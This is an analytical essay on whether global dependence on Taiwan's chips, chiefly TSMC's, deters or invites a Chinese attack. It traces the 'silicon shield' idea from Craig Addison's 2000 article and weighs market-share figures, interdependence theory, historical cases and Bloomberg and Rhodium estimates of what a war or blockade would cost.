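# Taiwan's silicon shield and whether dependence on its chips deters or invites war

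## What Taiwan makes, who depends on it and where the silicon shield idea came from

The silicon shield is the claim that the world's dependence on computer chips from Taiwan protects the island from China, either by deterring an attack or by leading other countries to defend it. Most of that dependence is on one firm, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, including nearly all the processors that train and run leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Critics say that the chips do little to restrain Beijing, or that they make Taiwan a more tempting target.

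The dispute over Taiwan predates the microchip. In 1949 the government of the Republic of China lost a civil war to the Communists and retreated to the island, which lies off China's southeast coast and now has about 23 million people. The People's Republic of China, which the Communists founded on the mainland, has claimed Taiwan ever since but has never governed it. Taiwan has its own army, currency and courts, and since 1996 its voters have elected their president directly. Most of the world's governments recognise Beijing and deal with Taipei only unofficially. Beijing says it would prefer to unify with Taiwan peacefully, but it has not ruled out force.

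The United States moved its recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. It still sells the island weapons under that year's Taiwan Relations Act, which does not promise that American forces would fight. Presidents have mostly declined to say whether they would, a practice known as strategic ambiguity. The idea is that Beijing must plan for a war with the United States, while Taipei cannot count on American help if it provokes a war by declaring formal independence. Joe Biden said several times as president that American forces would defend Taiwan. Donald Trump has again declined to say. After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that American policy on Taiwan had not changed, according to Focus Taiwan.

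### From an American design to a data centre

An AI chip usually starts as a design at an American company such as Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom. American firms had more than 90 percent of the market for advanced processors, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body. Three firms based in the United States, one of them European-owned, supplied 85 percent of the software that engineers use to lay out chips. Nvidia owns no factory that could make its chips, so it sends the finished designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. TSMC pioneered that business when it opened in 1987.

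The factory, or fab, starts with blank discs of very pure silicon called wafers. Machines coat each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the surface and lay down new material. They repeat these steps for months, building the chip layer by layer. The industry labels each generation of this process in nanometres (nm). The number once described the size of a feature on the chip and is now closer to a model name, but a smaller number still means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same area.

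The fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for the finest layers, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines. In each machine, a laser vaporises about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and the vapour gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Mirrors from the German firm Zeiss direct the light onto the wafer in a vacuum, because air would absorb it. BCG and SIA counted about 100,000 parts in a machine, from more than 5,000 suppliers. Taiwan's chipmaking is therefore a chokepoint (a stage of a supply chain where buyers cannot quickly replace the few suppliers) that depends on another, the supply of EUV machines.

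To be useful for AI, a finished processor still needs memory that can supply huge amounts of data very fast, and ordinary memory elsewhere in the computer is too slow. Advanced packaging solves this by joining the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single unit, with dense wiring between them. The memory comes from two South Korean firms, SK hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron. TSMC does much of the joining, with a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). According to the list in *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), all of TSMC's advanced packaging plants were in Taiwan as of December 2025. Tung Chen-yuan is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an obvious interest in the island looking indispensable, though most of the book's figures come from market researchers and a Taiwanese research institute.

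An AI processor typically goes through its two hardest manufacturing steps, wafer fabrication and packaging, in Taiwan. In BCG and SIA's example of a smartphone processor, by contrast, the wafer leaves Taiwan for packaging in Malaysia, and the chip then goes into a phone in China. TSMC's capacity at each step therefore limits the world's supply of AI processors. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), from the market research firm IDC, reported that TSMC had raised its monthly targets to 165,000 wafers for its 3 nm process and 125,000 for CoWoS packaging. After packaging, Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Wistron build the processors into servers for data centres, many of them in the United States.

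The buyers have few alternatives. Nvidia gets all of its top-tier processors from TSMC, according to a November 2025 report cited by Haver Analytics, and TSMC also supplies AMD and most other companies that design AI accelerators (Taipei Times, 2025). China depends on Taiwan too. American export controls bar it from buying many of the best AI chips, but its factories assemble a large part of the world's electronics, so about 35 percent of all chip shipments went there by BCG and SIA's 2021 count. BCG and SIA also estimated that year, before the AI boom, that permanently replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion.

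### Market shares, and the "90 percent"

TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the Taipei research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 percent and China's largest foundry, SMIC, third with 5.4 percent, according to 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. TSMC's share depends heavily on how the market is defined. Zeng at IDC expected it to be 44 percent in 2026 under a wider definition that includes packaging firms and companies such as Intel that make chips of their own design.

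Foundry revenue also counts a $30,000 AI processor in the same total as the chip in a washing machine. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), which the trade body again wrote with BCG, has the most useful breakdown by type of chip, showing factory capacity by location in 2022. Logic chips do calculations, and DRAM is the main working memory of computers.

| Type of chip | Taiwan's share of world capacity, 2022 | Largest other producer |
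|---|---|---|
| Logic, below 10 nm | 69% | South Korea, 31% |
| Logic, 10 to 22 nm | 40% | United States, 28% |
| Logic, 28 nm and older | 30% | China, 33% |
| DRAM memory | 20% | South Korea, 52% |
| All chips | 18% | China, 24% |

Taiwan is thus a middling producer of chips overall but dominates the newest logic chips. The gap is likely to widen, since China is building older-generation plants very fast. TrendForce forecasts, in figures Tung reproduces, that Taiwan's share of older-generation foundry capacity will fall from 53 percent in 2021 to 26 percent in 2030, while China's rises from 22 to 53 percent. Processes of 7 nm and below brought in 79 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, a report on the company's results.

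People usually quote a different number, that Taiwan makes 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. That figure seems to come from an April 2021 study in which BCG and SIA reported that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nm and South Korea had the other 8 percent. The data were for 2019 and describe how much factories in each place could produce. These chips were so new that they made up only 2 percent of all chip capacity at the time.

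The figure's meaning has shifted since. The US government's trade commission, the USITC, repeated it fairly faithfully, as 92 percent of capacity for the most advanced chips, alongside Taiwan's 21 percent of all chip capacity. But by April 2026, *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) said that TSMC produces more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips. That changes BCG and SIA's claim about Taiwan's capacity into one about a single company's production. The new claim may be true for some definition of "most advanced", but a chapter in a WTO report gives a slightly lower figure, "well over 85%" for TSMC in 2022.

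The original measure had fallen to 69 percent by 2022 in BCG and SIA's own recount, shown in the table, probably because Samsung had built a lot of new capacity rather than because TSMC had cut any. They forecast 47 percent for 2032. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute expects 61 percent in 2029 for processes of 6 nm and below, so a figure somewhere in the sixties seems about right for today, although the two counts use different cutoffs.

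For AI, though, that lower figure understates Taiwan's importance. It is based on capacity, which counts a Samsung production line as equal to a TSMC one, although customers don't see them as equal. TrendForce expected Samsung to have about 21 percent of the three big manufacturers' advanced capacity at the end of 2025, yet its foundry business earns under 6 percent of the world's foundry revenue, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because foundry revenue includes older chips. Samsung has had trouble with yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work. The 90 percent figure is therefore out of date as a measure of the world's advanced factories, but if anything it is too low for the processors that AI companies most want.

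### How the idea began

Taiwan entered the chip industry deliberately, partly out of fear. As governments switched their recognition to Beijing in the 1970s, officials in Taipei looked for an industry that would make the island harder to ignore. In 1976 they paid the American firm RCA $3.5 million for a chipmaking process then about a decade behind the best, and sent young engineers to the United States to learn it, according to a Taipei Times review of a documentary by the journalist Craig Addison. Critics in Taiwan called it a lot of money for a novelty.

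According to the Taipei Times, Addison also coined the phrase "silicon shield". *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000), published in the International Herald Tribune on 29 September 2000, argued that Taiwan already had some protection, whether or not the United States built a missile shield for East Asia. The article reads oddly today because it barely mentions advanced chips. It is about computers, networking equipment and the other hardware of the internet boom, of which Taiwan was the world's third-largest producer. TSMC appears once, in a list after the computer makers Acer and Quanta. In 2000, several countries still made the most advanced chips, and Taiwan was nowhere near having a monopoly.

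The dependence Addison described did not last. Over the following decade, Taiwanese firms moved most of their laptop assembly to mainland China, where labour was cheaper. A narrower but much deeper dependence on leading-edge chips later replaced it. People have talked of a silicon shield since 2000, and China has not invaded in that time, but because the dependence has changed, this is little evidence of whether today's version works.

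Addison's evidence was thin and included no interviews with Chinese officials. In 1996 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan to intimidate voters before the presidential election, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. Addison read the American response as a warning that Washington would not let anyone disrupt the island's exports. But the United States had backed Taiwan in crises in the 1950s, when the island exported sugar and rice, so it could have sent the carriers without any concern for exports. Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president in 1996, told Addison in the documentary that China had never meant to attack. He said the army was pressing Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, to send Taiwan a message. William Perry, the American defence secretary during the crisis, agreed that the shield raises the stakes but said it was not an absolute deterrent.

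The book *Silicon Shield: Taiwan's Protection Against Chinese Attack* followed in 2001, and then the documentary. The best-known description of the idea is "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction". The Taipei Times review attributes it to Andy Grove, the longtime head of Intel, but gives no date or occasion for the remark. Mutually assured destruction was the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. The comparison is loose, because the Chinese state would survive a shutdown of Taiwan's fabs. Nuclear retaliation is also a deliberate strike on the attacker, whereas a shutdown would do damage without anyone deciding to retaliate, and would hurt Japan, Germany and the United States as well as China.

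Taiwan's leaders adopted the idea after its chips became famous. Tsai Ing-wen, president from 2016 to 2024, used the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2021 essay in Foreign Affairs, and Taiwanese commonly call TSMC the sacred mountain that protects the nation. Her successor, Lai Ching-te (William Lai), has put the idea more diplomatically. At a chip industry show in September 2026, he presented Taiwan as a partner that keeps its promises to supply the world and credited its success to democracy and the rule of law, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan’s chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says* (2026). Taipei also signalled there that it would share the benefits with friendly countries, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure to share AI* (2026). It is less willing to share the technology, and when TSMC announced another $100 billion of American investment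 in July 2026, the government said it would work to keep the most advanced processes at home, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

### Two claims in one phrase

People who invoke the silicon shield often switch between two arguments, and Addison did so within a single page. One is that China would hold back to avoid harming itself. The other is that the United States, perhaps with Japan, would intervene to protect its supplies. Addison thought American action "highly probable" and compared it with the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. In Addison's view, the coalition acted more for the oil than for the Kuwaitis.

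In the original article, Addison left a gap in the first argument. He wrote at length about the trillions of dollars that investors in American, Japanese and European technology companies would lose, then said that Jiang Zemin, a trained engineer and former electronics minister, must understand this, but he did not explain why American losses should restrain a Chinese leader. The version in which China would mainly hurt itself became prominent later. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made this case in a 2022 CNN interview, saying that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate and cause economic turmoil on both sides of the strait.

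Strategists distinguish between deterrence by punishment, which discourages an attack by threatening losses that outweigh its gains, and deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. China's own losses from a war over Taiwan would be an unusual form of punishment, because they would follow from the fighting whether or not any government chose to inflict them. That makes the threat easy to believe, but it also means that nobody can adjust or withdraw it in return for better behaviour. The threat also does nothing to physically stop an invasion force from landing.

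If the United States intervened, it would rely mainly on denial, using submarines and missiles that might keep Chinese troops from getting ashore or staying there. That prospect deters Beijing only if its leaders believe both that the Americans would come and that they could win. Taiwan's share of the chip market affects only the first belief, by giving Washington a reason to intervene.

Either argument can also fail while the other holds. If China learned to make its own leading-edge chips, it would have less to lose from a war, but American companies would need TSMC as much as before. If the United States made enough of these chips at home, it would have one less reason to fight, but China's electronics industry would still have as much to lose if it kept buying from Taiwan.

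## Whether economic losses would restrain Beijing

The claim that China would hold back to avoid harming itself depends on how two quantities compare. Let B be what China's leaders expect to gain by attacking Taiwan, after subtracting expected losses from casualties, sanctions, possible defeat and everything else except disrupted chip supplies. Let L be what they expect to lose from that disruption. Both are measured in the same arbitrary units and include things with no market price, such as how much the leaders value unification. If the leaders choose the option they think is better, they will attack when B is greater than L.

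Suppose L is 50. The outcome then depends on B:

| B | Net gain from attacking (B − 50) | What China does | What China would do if it lost no chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −60 | Holds back | Holds back |
| 30 | −20 | Holds back | Attacks |
| 80 | 30 | Attacks | Attacks |

The chips change the decision only in the middle row, where B is positive but smaller than L. A larger loss extends that range only at its upper end. If L rose from 50 to 60, it would newly restrain only leaders whose B lay between 50 and 60.

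An outside observer can't tell the first two rows apart, because China holds back in both. The first row may describe the present. Bloomberg Economics (2026) judged that Beijing probably still sees an all-out attack as too risky, since American forces might defeat it and a failed invasion would be a disaster for the Communist Party. If that is right, B is negative for military and political reasons, and the chips are not yet restraining Beijing. They would start to matter if China's forces grew strong enough, or American support weak enough, to push B above zero.

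Because B already allows for the other costs, L should include only the extra harm from losing chips. If sanctions have already closed a phone factory, for example, a chip shortage does no further harm there. Most published estimates of the cost of a Taiwan war add everything together, so they are estimates of something larger than L.

### Trade as a reason for peace, or for war

The optimistic view, which predates the chip industry, is that countries with a lot of trade to lose will avoid fighting each other. IGCC's *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security*, from a University of California research institute, says that many policymakers and scholars expected global supply chains to produce a "commercial peace" of this kind. That confidence has faded, partly because governments have found they can use supply chains as weapons. The institute points to 2010, when China held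 back exports of refined rare earth minerals that Japan's high-tech manufacturers needed.

The political scientist Stephen Brooks focused on the gains from conquest rather than the losses from war. An invader can take the coal from a captured mine but may get very little from a modern factory, because its designs, parts, machines and customers are in other countries that can withhold them. As companies spread production across borders, conquest therefore becomes less profitable, which lowers the part of B that comes from economic plunder. That part may be small for Taiwan, because Beijing's claim is decades older than the island's chip industry and unification would keep its political value even if every fab were destroyed.

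Dale Copeland, another political scientist, has a theory of why the same dependence can keep the peace at one time and help to start a war at another. As *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) summarises it, dependence restrains leaders only while they expect to keep their access to markets and resources. L is really the gap between the trade a country would have in peace and the trade it would have in war. If leaders expect foreign suppliers to cut them off whatever they do, the gap closes. Suppose China expected to lose four-fifths of its access to Taiwan's chips even without a war. An L of 50 would shrink to 10, and a leadership with a B of 30 would switch from holding back to attacking, although it wanted Taiwan no more than before.

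A country's total trade is also a poor guide to how much it would lose in a war, since a missing part worth a few dollars can stop the assembly of a car. *Trade and War* (Tzavellas and Wei, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which two states bargain over a dispute while linked by a worldwide network of suppliers and customers. Each knows how much damage a war would do through the network but not how well the other could manage without a deal, so they can misjudge each other and end up fighting. In the model, the probability of war depends on the two states' positions in the network as well as on how open they are to trade.

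In bargaining, the other side also reacts to L, which a simple comparison of B and L leaves out. If Taipei or Washington came to believe that the losses would always keep China from going to war, either might concede less or take more risks. A large L could then make a crisis more likely even as it made China more reluctant to fight.

### Japan in 1941 and Russia in 2022

Japan before Pearl Harbor is the classic case of dependence leading to war. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, Washington froze Japan's assets, which in practice stopped the oil shipments. If Japan waited, its navy would run out of fuel. That December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and invaded Southeast Asia, where it captured the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

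While American oil was still arriving, the prospect of losing it gave Japan a good reason not to fight the United States. After the freeze, L was close to zero because Japan had already lost the oil. B had probably risen as well, since the fields to the south now met an urgent need. This fits Copeland's theory closely. But Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the freeze was a response to its expansion, so the case is better evidence about why Japan attacked when it did than about what made it an aggressor. The conquest didn't solve Japan's oil problem for long. American submarines sank the tankers, and by 1945 hardly any of the oil was reaching Japan.

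The parallel with China is obvious, since American export controls have already reduced its access to Taiwan's best chips. The parallel is weaker for seizure, because a captured fab, unlike an oil field, probably would not produce for whoever holds it.

Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its dependence on European customers, who bought most of its exported gas, and despite falling share prices at home. Europe relied so heavily on the gas that many politicians there thought of the trade as a guarantee of good behaviour. Investors could see trouble coming, and by the day of the invasion the Moscow stock exchange's main index had fallen nearly 30 percent from its peak the previous October, according to *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, a December 2022 study by the New York research firm Rhodium Group.

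Pham and Scholten say that Russia then redirected its energy exports with "manageable disruption". That is truer of oil, which tankers could take to India, than of gas, much of which had no pipeline to another buyer. But the economy as a whole held up better than most people expected. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that it would shrink by 8.5 percent that year, but according to later official figures it shrank by less than 2 percent. Forecasts of wartime losses can be far too high if forecasters underestimate how fast firms and governments adapt.

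How far Russia's experience applies to China is debatable. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* notes that China's economy is ten times the size of Russia's and far more integrated into world trade and finance. Beijing therefore has more to lose, but other countries would also lose more by punishing it, so they might impose milder sanctions. Russia was also selling things that other countries wanted, whereas China would lose access to chips that nobody else makes in sufficient quantity, which puts it closer to Japan's position. It would risk its export markets at the same time.

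Both cases show that trade can fail to prevent a war, but they cannot show how often it succeeds, because historians have no invasion to study when trade prevents one.

### Whether chips are different from oil and gas

Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten accept that ordinary trade did little to stop these wars, but argue that chips are different. They think the kind of goods a country trades matters more than the amount. A country that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel is, they argue, much more vulnerable than one that exports $1 billion of lithography optics that nobody can replace. Taiwan's fabs depend on ASML's machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals, all of which are similarly hard to replace. Pham and Scholten call this arrangement, in which TSMC is only one of the shields, a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields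 together.

The argument has two parts, which affect different sides of the calculation. One is that China could not take over the industry by seizing Taiwan, because foreign suppliers would cut it off. This lowers B only by whatever Beijing had hoped to gain from owning the fabs. If Pham and Scholten are right that a self-contained TSMC would tempt China to invade, then its reliance on foreign suppliers removes that temptation but not the older political reasons for wanting the island.

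China also still needs those suppliers for its own factories, so it would suffer if they cut it off after an attack. That loss would come more from its dependence on the Netherlands, Japan and the United States than from its dependence on Taiwan. China already cannot buy EUV machines, so nobody can deter it by threatening to stop selling them. Pham and Scholten make a similar point about export controls in general.

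Their main evidence is an article in the Review of International Political Economy, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). It covers all international crises and examines which escalated, comparing trade within global value chains, where several countries contribute to making one product, with ordinary trade. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers record the features of each case and look for combinations that regularly accompany an outcome. Such an analysis might show that crises between countries that share both a supply chain and an ally almost never turn into wars. Pham and Scholten conclude that value chains generally promote peace, and that bringing production home can unintentionally make peace less secure.

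This is useful evidence about the direction of the effect, but it can't provide a value for L. Qualitative comparative analysis identifies combinations of conditions, not effect sizes such as the percentage by which a supply chain lowers the chance of war. The comparison is also broader than the argument about chokepoints, because much value-chain trade is in parts that buyers could get elsewhere, such as car wiring. For irreplaceable goods, the article relies on a case study of the chip industry and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington. That case study illustrates how the mechanism could work there but can't test it independently.

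A list of crises also leaves out any dispute that trade kept from becoming a crisis, which makes it less useful for studying deterrence. Countries with dense value chains tend to be rich, and many are allied with one another, so it is hard to know how much of the peace between them comes from trade. China and Taiwan are an unusual pair by comparison, because China claims Taiwan as its territory. Pham and Scholten themselves say that chokepoints share some of the weaknesses of economic integration in general, and that a war over Taiwan could still happen with the supply chains intact.

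### What a war or blockade would cost China

Rhodium Group's 2022 study estimated that a Chinese blockade stopping all of Taiwan's trade would put well over $2 trillion of annual economic activity at risk. About $1.6 trillion of this, or two-thirds of the total, was revenue at companies that need Taiwan's chips. Other trade with Taiwan accounted for $565 billion, and at least $270 billion was China's trade with the rest of the world, which would suffer as nervous lenders stopped financing shipments.

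Rhodium Group based the chip figure on a deliberately simple rule that if TSMC supplies 70 percent of the chipsets in the world's smartphones, 70 percent of smartphone revenue is at risk. Lost revenue is larger than lost output because the price of a phone's screen counts in the revenue of both the screen maker and the phone maker. Rhodium said it was not estimating a loss of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. It left out sanctions, fighting and most knock-on effects, so it regarded the total as a minimum. It also didn't divide the $1.6 trillion between countries, which makes the study hard to use for judging how losses would affect China's decision.

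The figures below are Bloomberg Economics' estimates of first-year GDP losses by country. Bloomberg Economics considers the "tensions" scenario, which involves small clashes or a gradual increase in Chinese pressure, the most likely of the five it modelled.

| Scenario | World | China | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tensions | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | not given |
| Year-long blockade | 5.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 12.5% |
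| War between the US and China | 9.6% | 11% | 6.6% | 40% |

The war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, which The Columbian reprinted in January 2024, gave an earlier version of the estimate, about $10 trillion. It presented that figure as somewhat reassuring because such a high cost gives every side a strong incentive to avoid war. The incentive exists, but whether it is strong enough depends on B, which the model doesn't estimate.

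China's economy is about 17 percent of the world's, so an 11 percent fall would be roughly $2 trillion, or a fifth of the global loss. In the blockade, China's share would be a little over a quarter. Most of the damage in either case would fall outside China. South Korea would lose 23 percent of its GDP in the war, and Japan 14.7 percent. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) expects a Taiwan crisis to do more harm than the disruption of oil shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, largely because of chips. That may give other governments a good reason to try to prevent a war, but foreign losses matter to Beijing only to the extent that they affect China in turn, for example through lost customers or by bringing other countries into the fight.

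The estimates depend heavily on a few assumptions. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war or blockade lasts a year, mainly to make the scenarios comparable, although it thinks a war could plausibly last a few months and a blockade would end much sooner. In a war, it assumes that trade between China and the United States stops completely and that American allies put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods. It also assumes a financial market shock about as big as the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Taiwan's 40 percent loss is based on other modern wars, not calculated by the model.

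The model's key assumption about chips is that production falls in line with supply, so a sector that loses 60 percent of its chips makes 60 percent less. The last big shortage gives some support for treating chips as a bottleneck. In 2021, average production of passenger cars fell by about 13 percent in Europe, nearly 20 percent in Germany and over 25 percent in Italy, according to European Central Bank figures cited by Rhodium Group. But the loss could be smaller than the model estimates, because manufacturers can draw on stocks, redesign products or save scarce chips for their most profitable ones. It could also be larger. Bloomberg Economics calculates that a war would cost more than 15 percent of world GDP if every industry that depends on chips stopped completely.

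#### How much of China's loss comes from chips

Bloomberg Economics attributes most of the losses that China, the United States and the world would suffer in the blockade to the semiconductor shortage, and a smaller share to tariffs. It does not break down China's losses in the war this way, but *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*, in Asia Business Daily, attributes 15.5 percentage points of South Korea's loss to chips, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance. Chips would therefore cause about two-thirds of South Korea's loss, though the proportion is probably lower for China.

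China has about 32 percent of the world's capacity for making older chips, and the war scenario assumes that it stops exporting them. This leaves more for its own factories, which still run short by 30 percent, while production elsewhere falls by 75 percent in advanced electronics and 65 percent in other industries that use chips. China also loses much more trade than South Korea does, because everyone else is putting tariffs on it.

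Where an industry loses both exports and chips, the Bloomberg Economics model also counts only the larger loss. If a factory's output would fall by 25 percent because foreigners stopped buying and by 30 percent because it ran out of chips, the model records a 30 percent fall. The factory would have lost 25 percent even with all the chips it wanted, so the shortage adds only 5 percentage points. L is the sum of these extra losses across the economy. In a war, it must be well below 11 percent of GDP, though the published figures don't show how far below.

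The blockade scenario assumes that output falls by 60 percent in advanced electronics and 30 percent in industries using older chips, apparently in China as elsewhere. China would then lose more from the chip shortage in a year-long blockade than in a war, because in a blockade it would still be exporting its own chips and would still have foreign customers whose orders it couldn't fill. If so, the silicon shield gives China a stronger reason to avoid a long blockade than an invasion, although people usually cite it as a deterrent to invasion. This conclusion would be weaker if China also stopped exporting chips during a blockade, which it could easily do.

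Losses would vary widely among Chinese companies. Bloomberg Economics expects Huawei to have some protection because it gets its chips from Chinese suppliers. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor buy most of theirs from Qualcomm and the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, and TSMC makes most of those chips. The state-owned shipping line Cosco could lose 63 to 68 percent of its revenue, but this loss would come from the collapse of seaborne trade and would happen whether or not Taiwan made chips.

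Much of the earliest damage would also have little to do with a chip shortage. *Scared Strait*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that "the conflict is the sanction". Investors would flee as soon as a war looked imminent, and in the short run this would hurt far more than any financial sanctions governments imposed. Effects on factories and shops would come later. Government sanctions could then add to the damage. A 2023 study by the Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group put the global cost of full sanctions by the G7 group of rich democracies at $3 trillion, as Mark Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post. These are all reasons for Beijing to avoid a war, and some are very strong, but they would exist, perhaps in a weaker form, even if Taiwan made no chips.

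### If Beijing has already accepted the cost

Even if all these numbers are right, the losses might not stop an invasion. Xi Jinping already knows that a war with the United States would be ruinous, and if he ordered one, he would presumably have decided that Taiwan was worth it. Logan Wright and Charlie Vest of Rhodium Group make this argument in their chapter of *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Glaser, Greitens and colleagues, 2025), a study for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. They assume that Beijing would start a major war only if it were so committed that the economic consequences were secondary, and they conclude that economic costs alone would be unlikely to deter it.

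This reasoning is somewhat circular, because a scenario that begins with an invasion includes only leaders whom the losses didn't deter. Those leaders are in the bottom row of the first table, with a B of 80. Leaders with a B of 30 don't order an invasion, so the scenario excludes them. Wright and Vest present their view of a major war as an interpretation of the scenario they were given, and their view can't show how many possible wars the losses would prevent.

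The objection is stronger if B changes suddenly. Bonnie Glaser, who edited the study, points out that Xi might think doing nothing would be worse for him than acting. If he believed that Taipei was about to separate permanently from China with American support, he would probably act even if he expected heavy casualties. B measures attacking against the alternative, so it rises when the alternative gets worse. A declaration of independence might raise it from −10 to 80 in a week, so that it spent little time in the range where chips would determine whether he attacked. Xi could also overestimate or underestimate the losses, and Glaser warns against using the study's estimates to infer what he believes.

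Even leaders who would accept the losses have reason to reduce them, however, and that can affect when they attack. Suppose B is 80 and L is 50, so attacking now yields 30. If Beijing expects to replace most of Taiwan's chips within five years, cutting L to 20, it can get 60 by waiting. In that case the chips would delay a war without ruling it out. The delay might still be worth a great deal to Taiwan, which could use the time to arm itself or outlast the leaders who wanted to invade. But if Beijing also expected B to fall to 40 over those five years, because Taiwan was getting harder to conquer, waiting would yield only 20 and Beijing would do better to attack at once.

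Economic losses can also affect how China acts. Bloomberg Economics estimates that steady pressure would cost China 0.6 percent of GDP and a year-long blockade 8.9 percent, which gives Beijing a clear reason to prefer pressure. A war would add only another 2.1 points to the loss from a blockade, so a government willing to bear a blockade might not be much deterred by the extra economic cost of war, leaving aside the military risk.

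Wright and Vest expect economic considerations to weigh most in a limited conflict. In the study's example, Chinese and Taiwanese forces clash at sea and in the air, China tries to close Taiwan's main ports for several weeks, and American warships escort merchant vessels through until both sides back down. Dozens of people die. China would be using force for a modest political purpose, such as sending a warning, so a modest economic loss could outweigh it. Wright and Vest describe an "escalation dilemma" in which Beijing has to look willing to go further to make Taiwan give way, but also has to convince customers and investors that life will soon return to normal in order to keep them.

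Wright and Vest think this dilemma has become sharper because China relies more on foreign demand than it did five years ago. Exports are about 20 percent of its GDP and support around 13 percent of its jobs. Bank and informal lending, which used to drive investment at home, grew by about 18 percent a year between 2007 and 2016 and about half as fast afterwards. The government also has less room to respond to economic trouble with more spending, because its combined deficits are nearly 9 percent of GDP. They think Beijing would be more likely to back down the longer its opponents could keep a limited confrontation going without giving way.

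Wright and Vest say there are few realistic ways for a small clash to grow into a major war by accident, since leaders can always choose to de-escalate. That seems too confident. Retreating in public damages a leader politically, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the chapter, and Bloomberg Economics thinks the danger of a misstep setting off a larger conflict is growing as the two sides' forces operate closer together.

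China's need for export markets and stable finances provides most of the restraint in this scenario. Chips matter less because manufacturers keep several weeks' supply in stock. Wright and Vest compare a brief quarantine to a typhoon, which also interrupts trade with Taiwan but lets businesses get by on their inventories. Losses would also grow unevenly, because markets would react little to a good deal of trouble and then violently once war looked likely. Beijing therefore has an incentive to do something quick, such as seizing a small piece of territory, or diverting shipping for a couple of weeks, extracting a concession and stopping before the stocks run out.

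## Whether the United States would fight to protect its chip supply

The second claim in the silicon shield argument is that the United States would go to war to protect its chip supply, and that China holds back because it expects this. If so, the chips deter China by lowering B, the gain its leaders expect from an attack after subtracting other losses, which include those from fighting American forces.

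The argument is that dependence on Taiwan's chips gives the United States a stronger motive to intervene. Beijing would then raise its estimate of the chance that American forces will come, and so expect to lose more by attacking. Suppose that fighting the United States as well as Taiwan would add 200 units to Beijing's losses. If Beijing puts the chance of American intervention at 50 percent, the expected extra loss is 100 units. If American dependence on chips raises the estimate to 60 percent, the expected extra loss rises to 120, so B falls by 20.

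Those 20 units could decide whether Beijing attacks. If B is 60 and China would lose 50 from disrupted chip supplies, its leadership gains 10 by attacking. If B falls to 40, it would lose 10, so it holds back. But the result depends on Beijing's estimate of whether the United States would fight, which may differ from what a president would do. If Washington became more willing to fight and Beijing didn't notice, the chips would make a war bigger without making it less likely. They also add little if Beijing already expects the Americans to come. At an estimate of 95 percent, they could add at most another 10 units. A Chinese government that sure of American intervention would also have a reason to start the war by striking American bases in Japan and Guam.

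There is little doubt that the United States depends on Taiwan for chips. TSMC produced wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona in October 2025, but they still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, according to David Feith, a former White House National Security Council official. Feith also dismissed rumours that the United States would no longer need Taiwan within 18 months, as Fan (2026) reported in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*. It is much harder to establish that this dependence would lead the United States to fight.

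### American commitments older than the chips

In January 1950 President Harry Truman announced that the United States would give no military aid or advice to the Chinese Nationalist forces on Taiwan. In June, two days after North Korea invaded South Korea, he ordered the US Seventh Fleet to prevent an attack on the island. Taiwan's economy had not changed, but Washington had become much more worried about communist expansion. The United States signed a defence treaty with Taipei in 1954. In 1958, when China was shelling Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island just off the mainland, American warships escorted supply vessels most of the way there.

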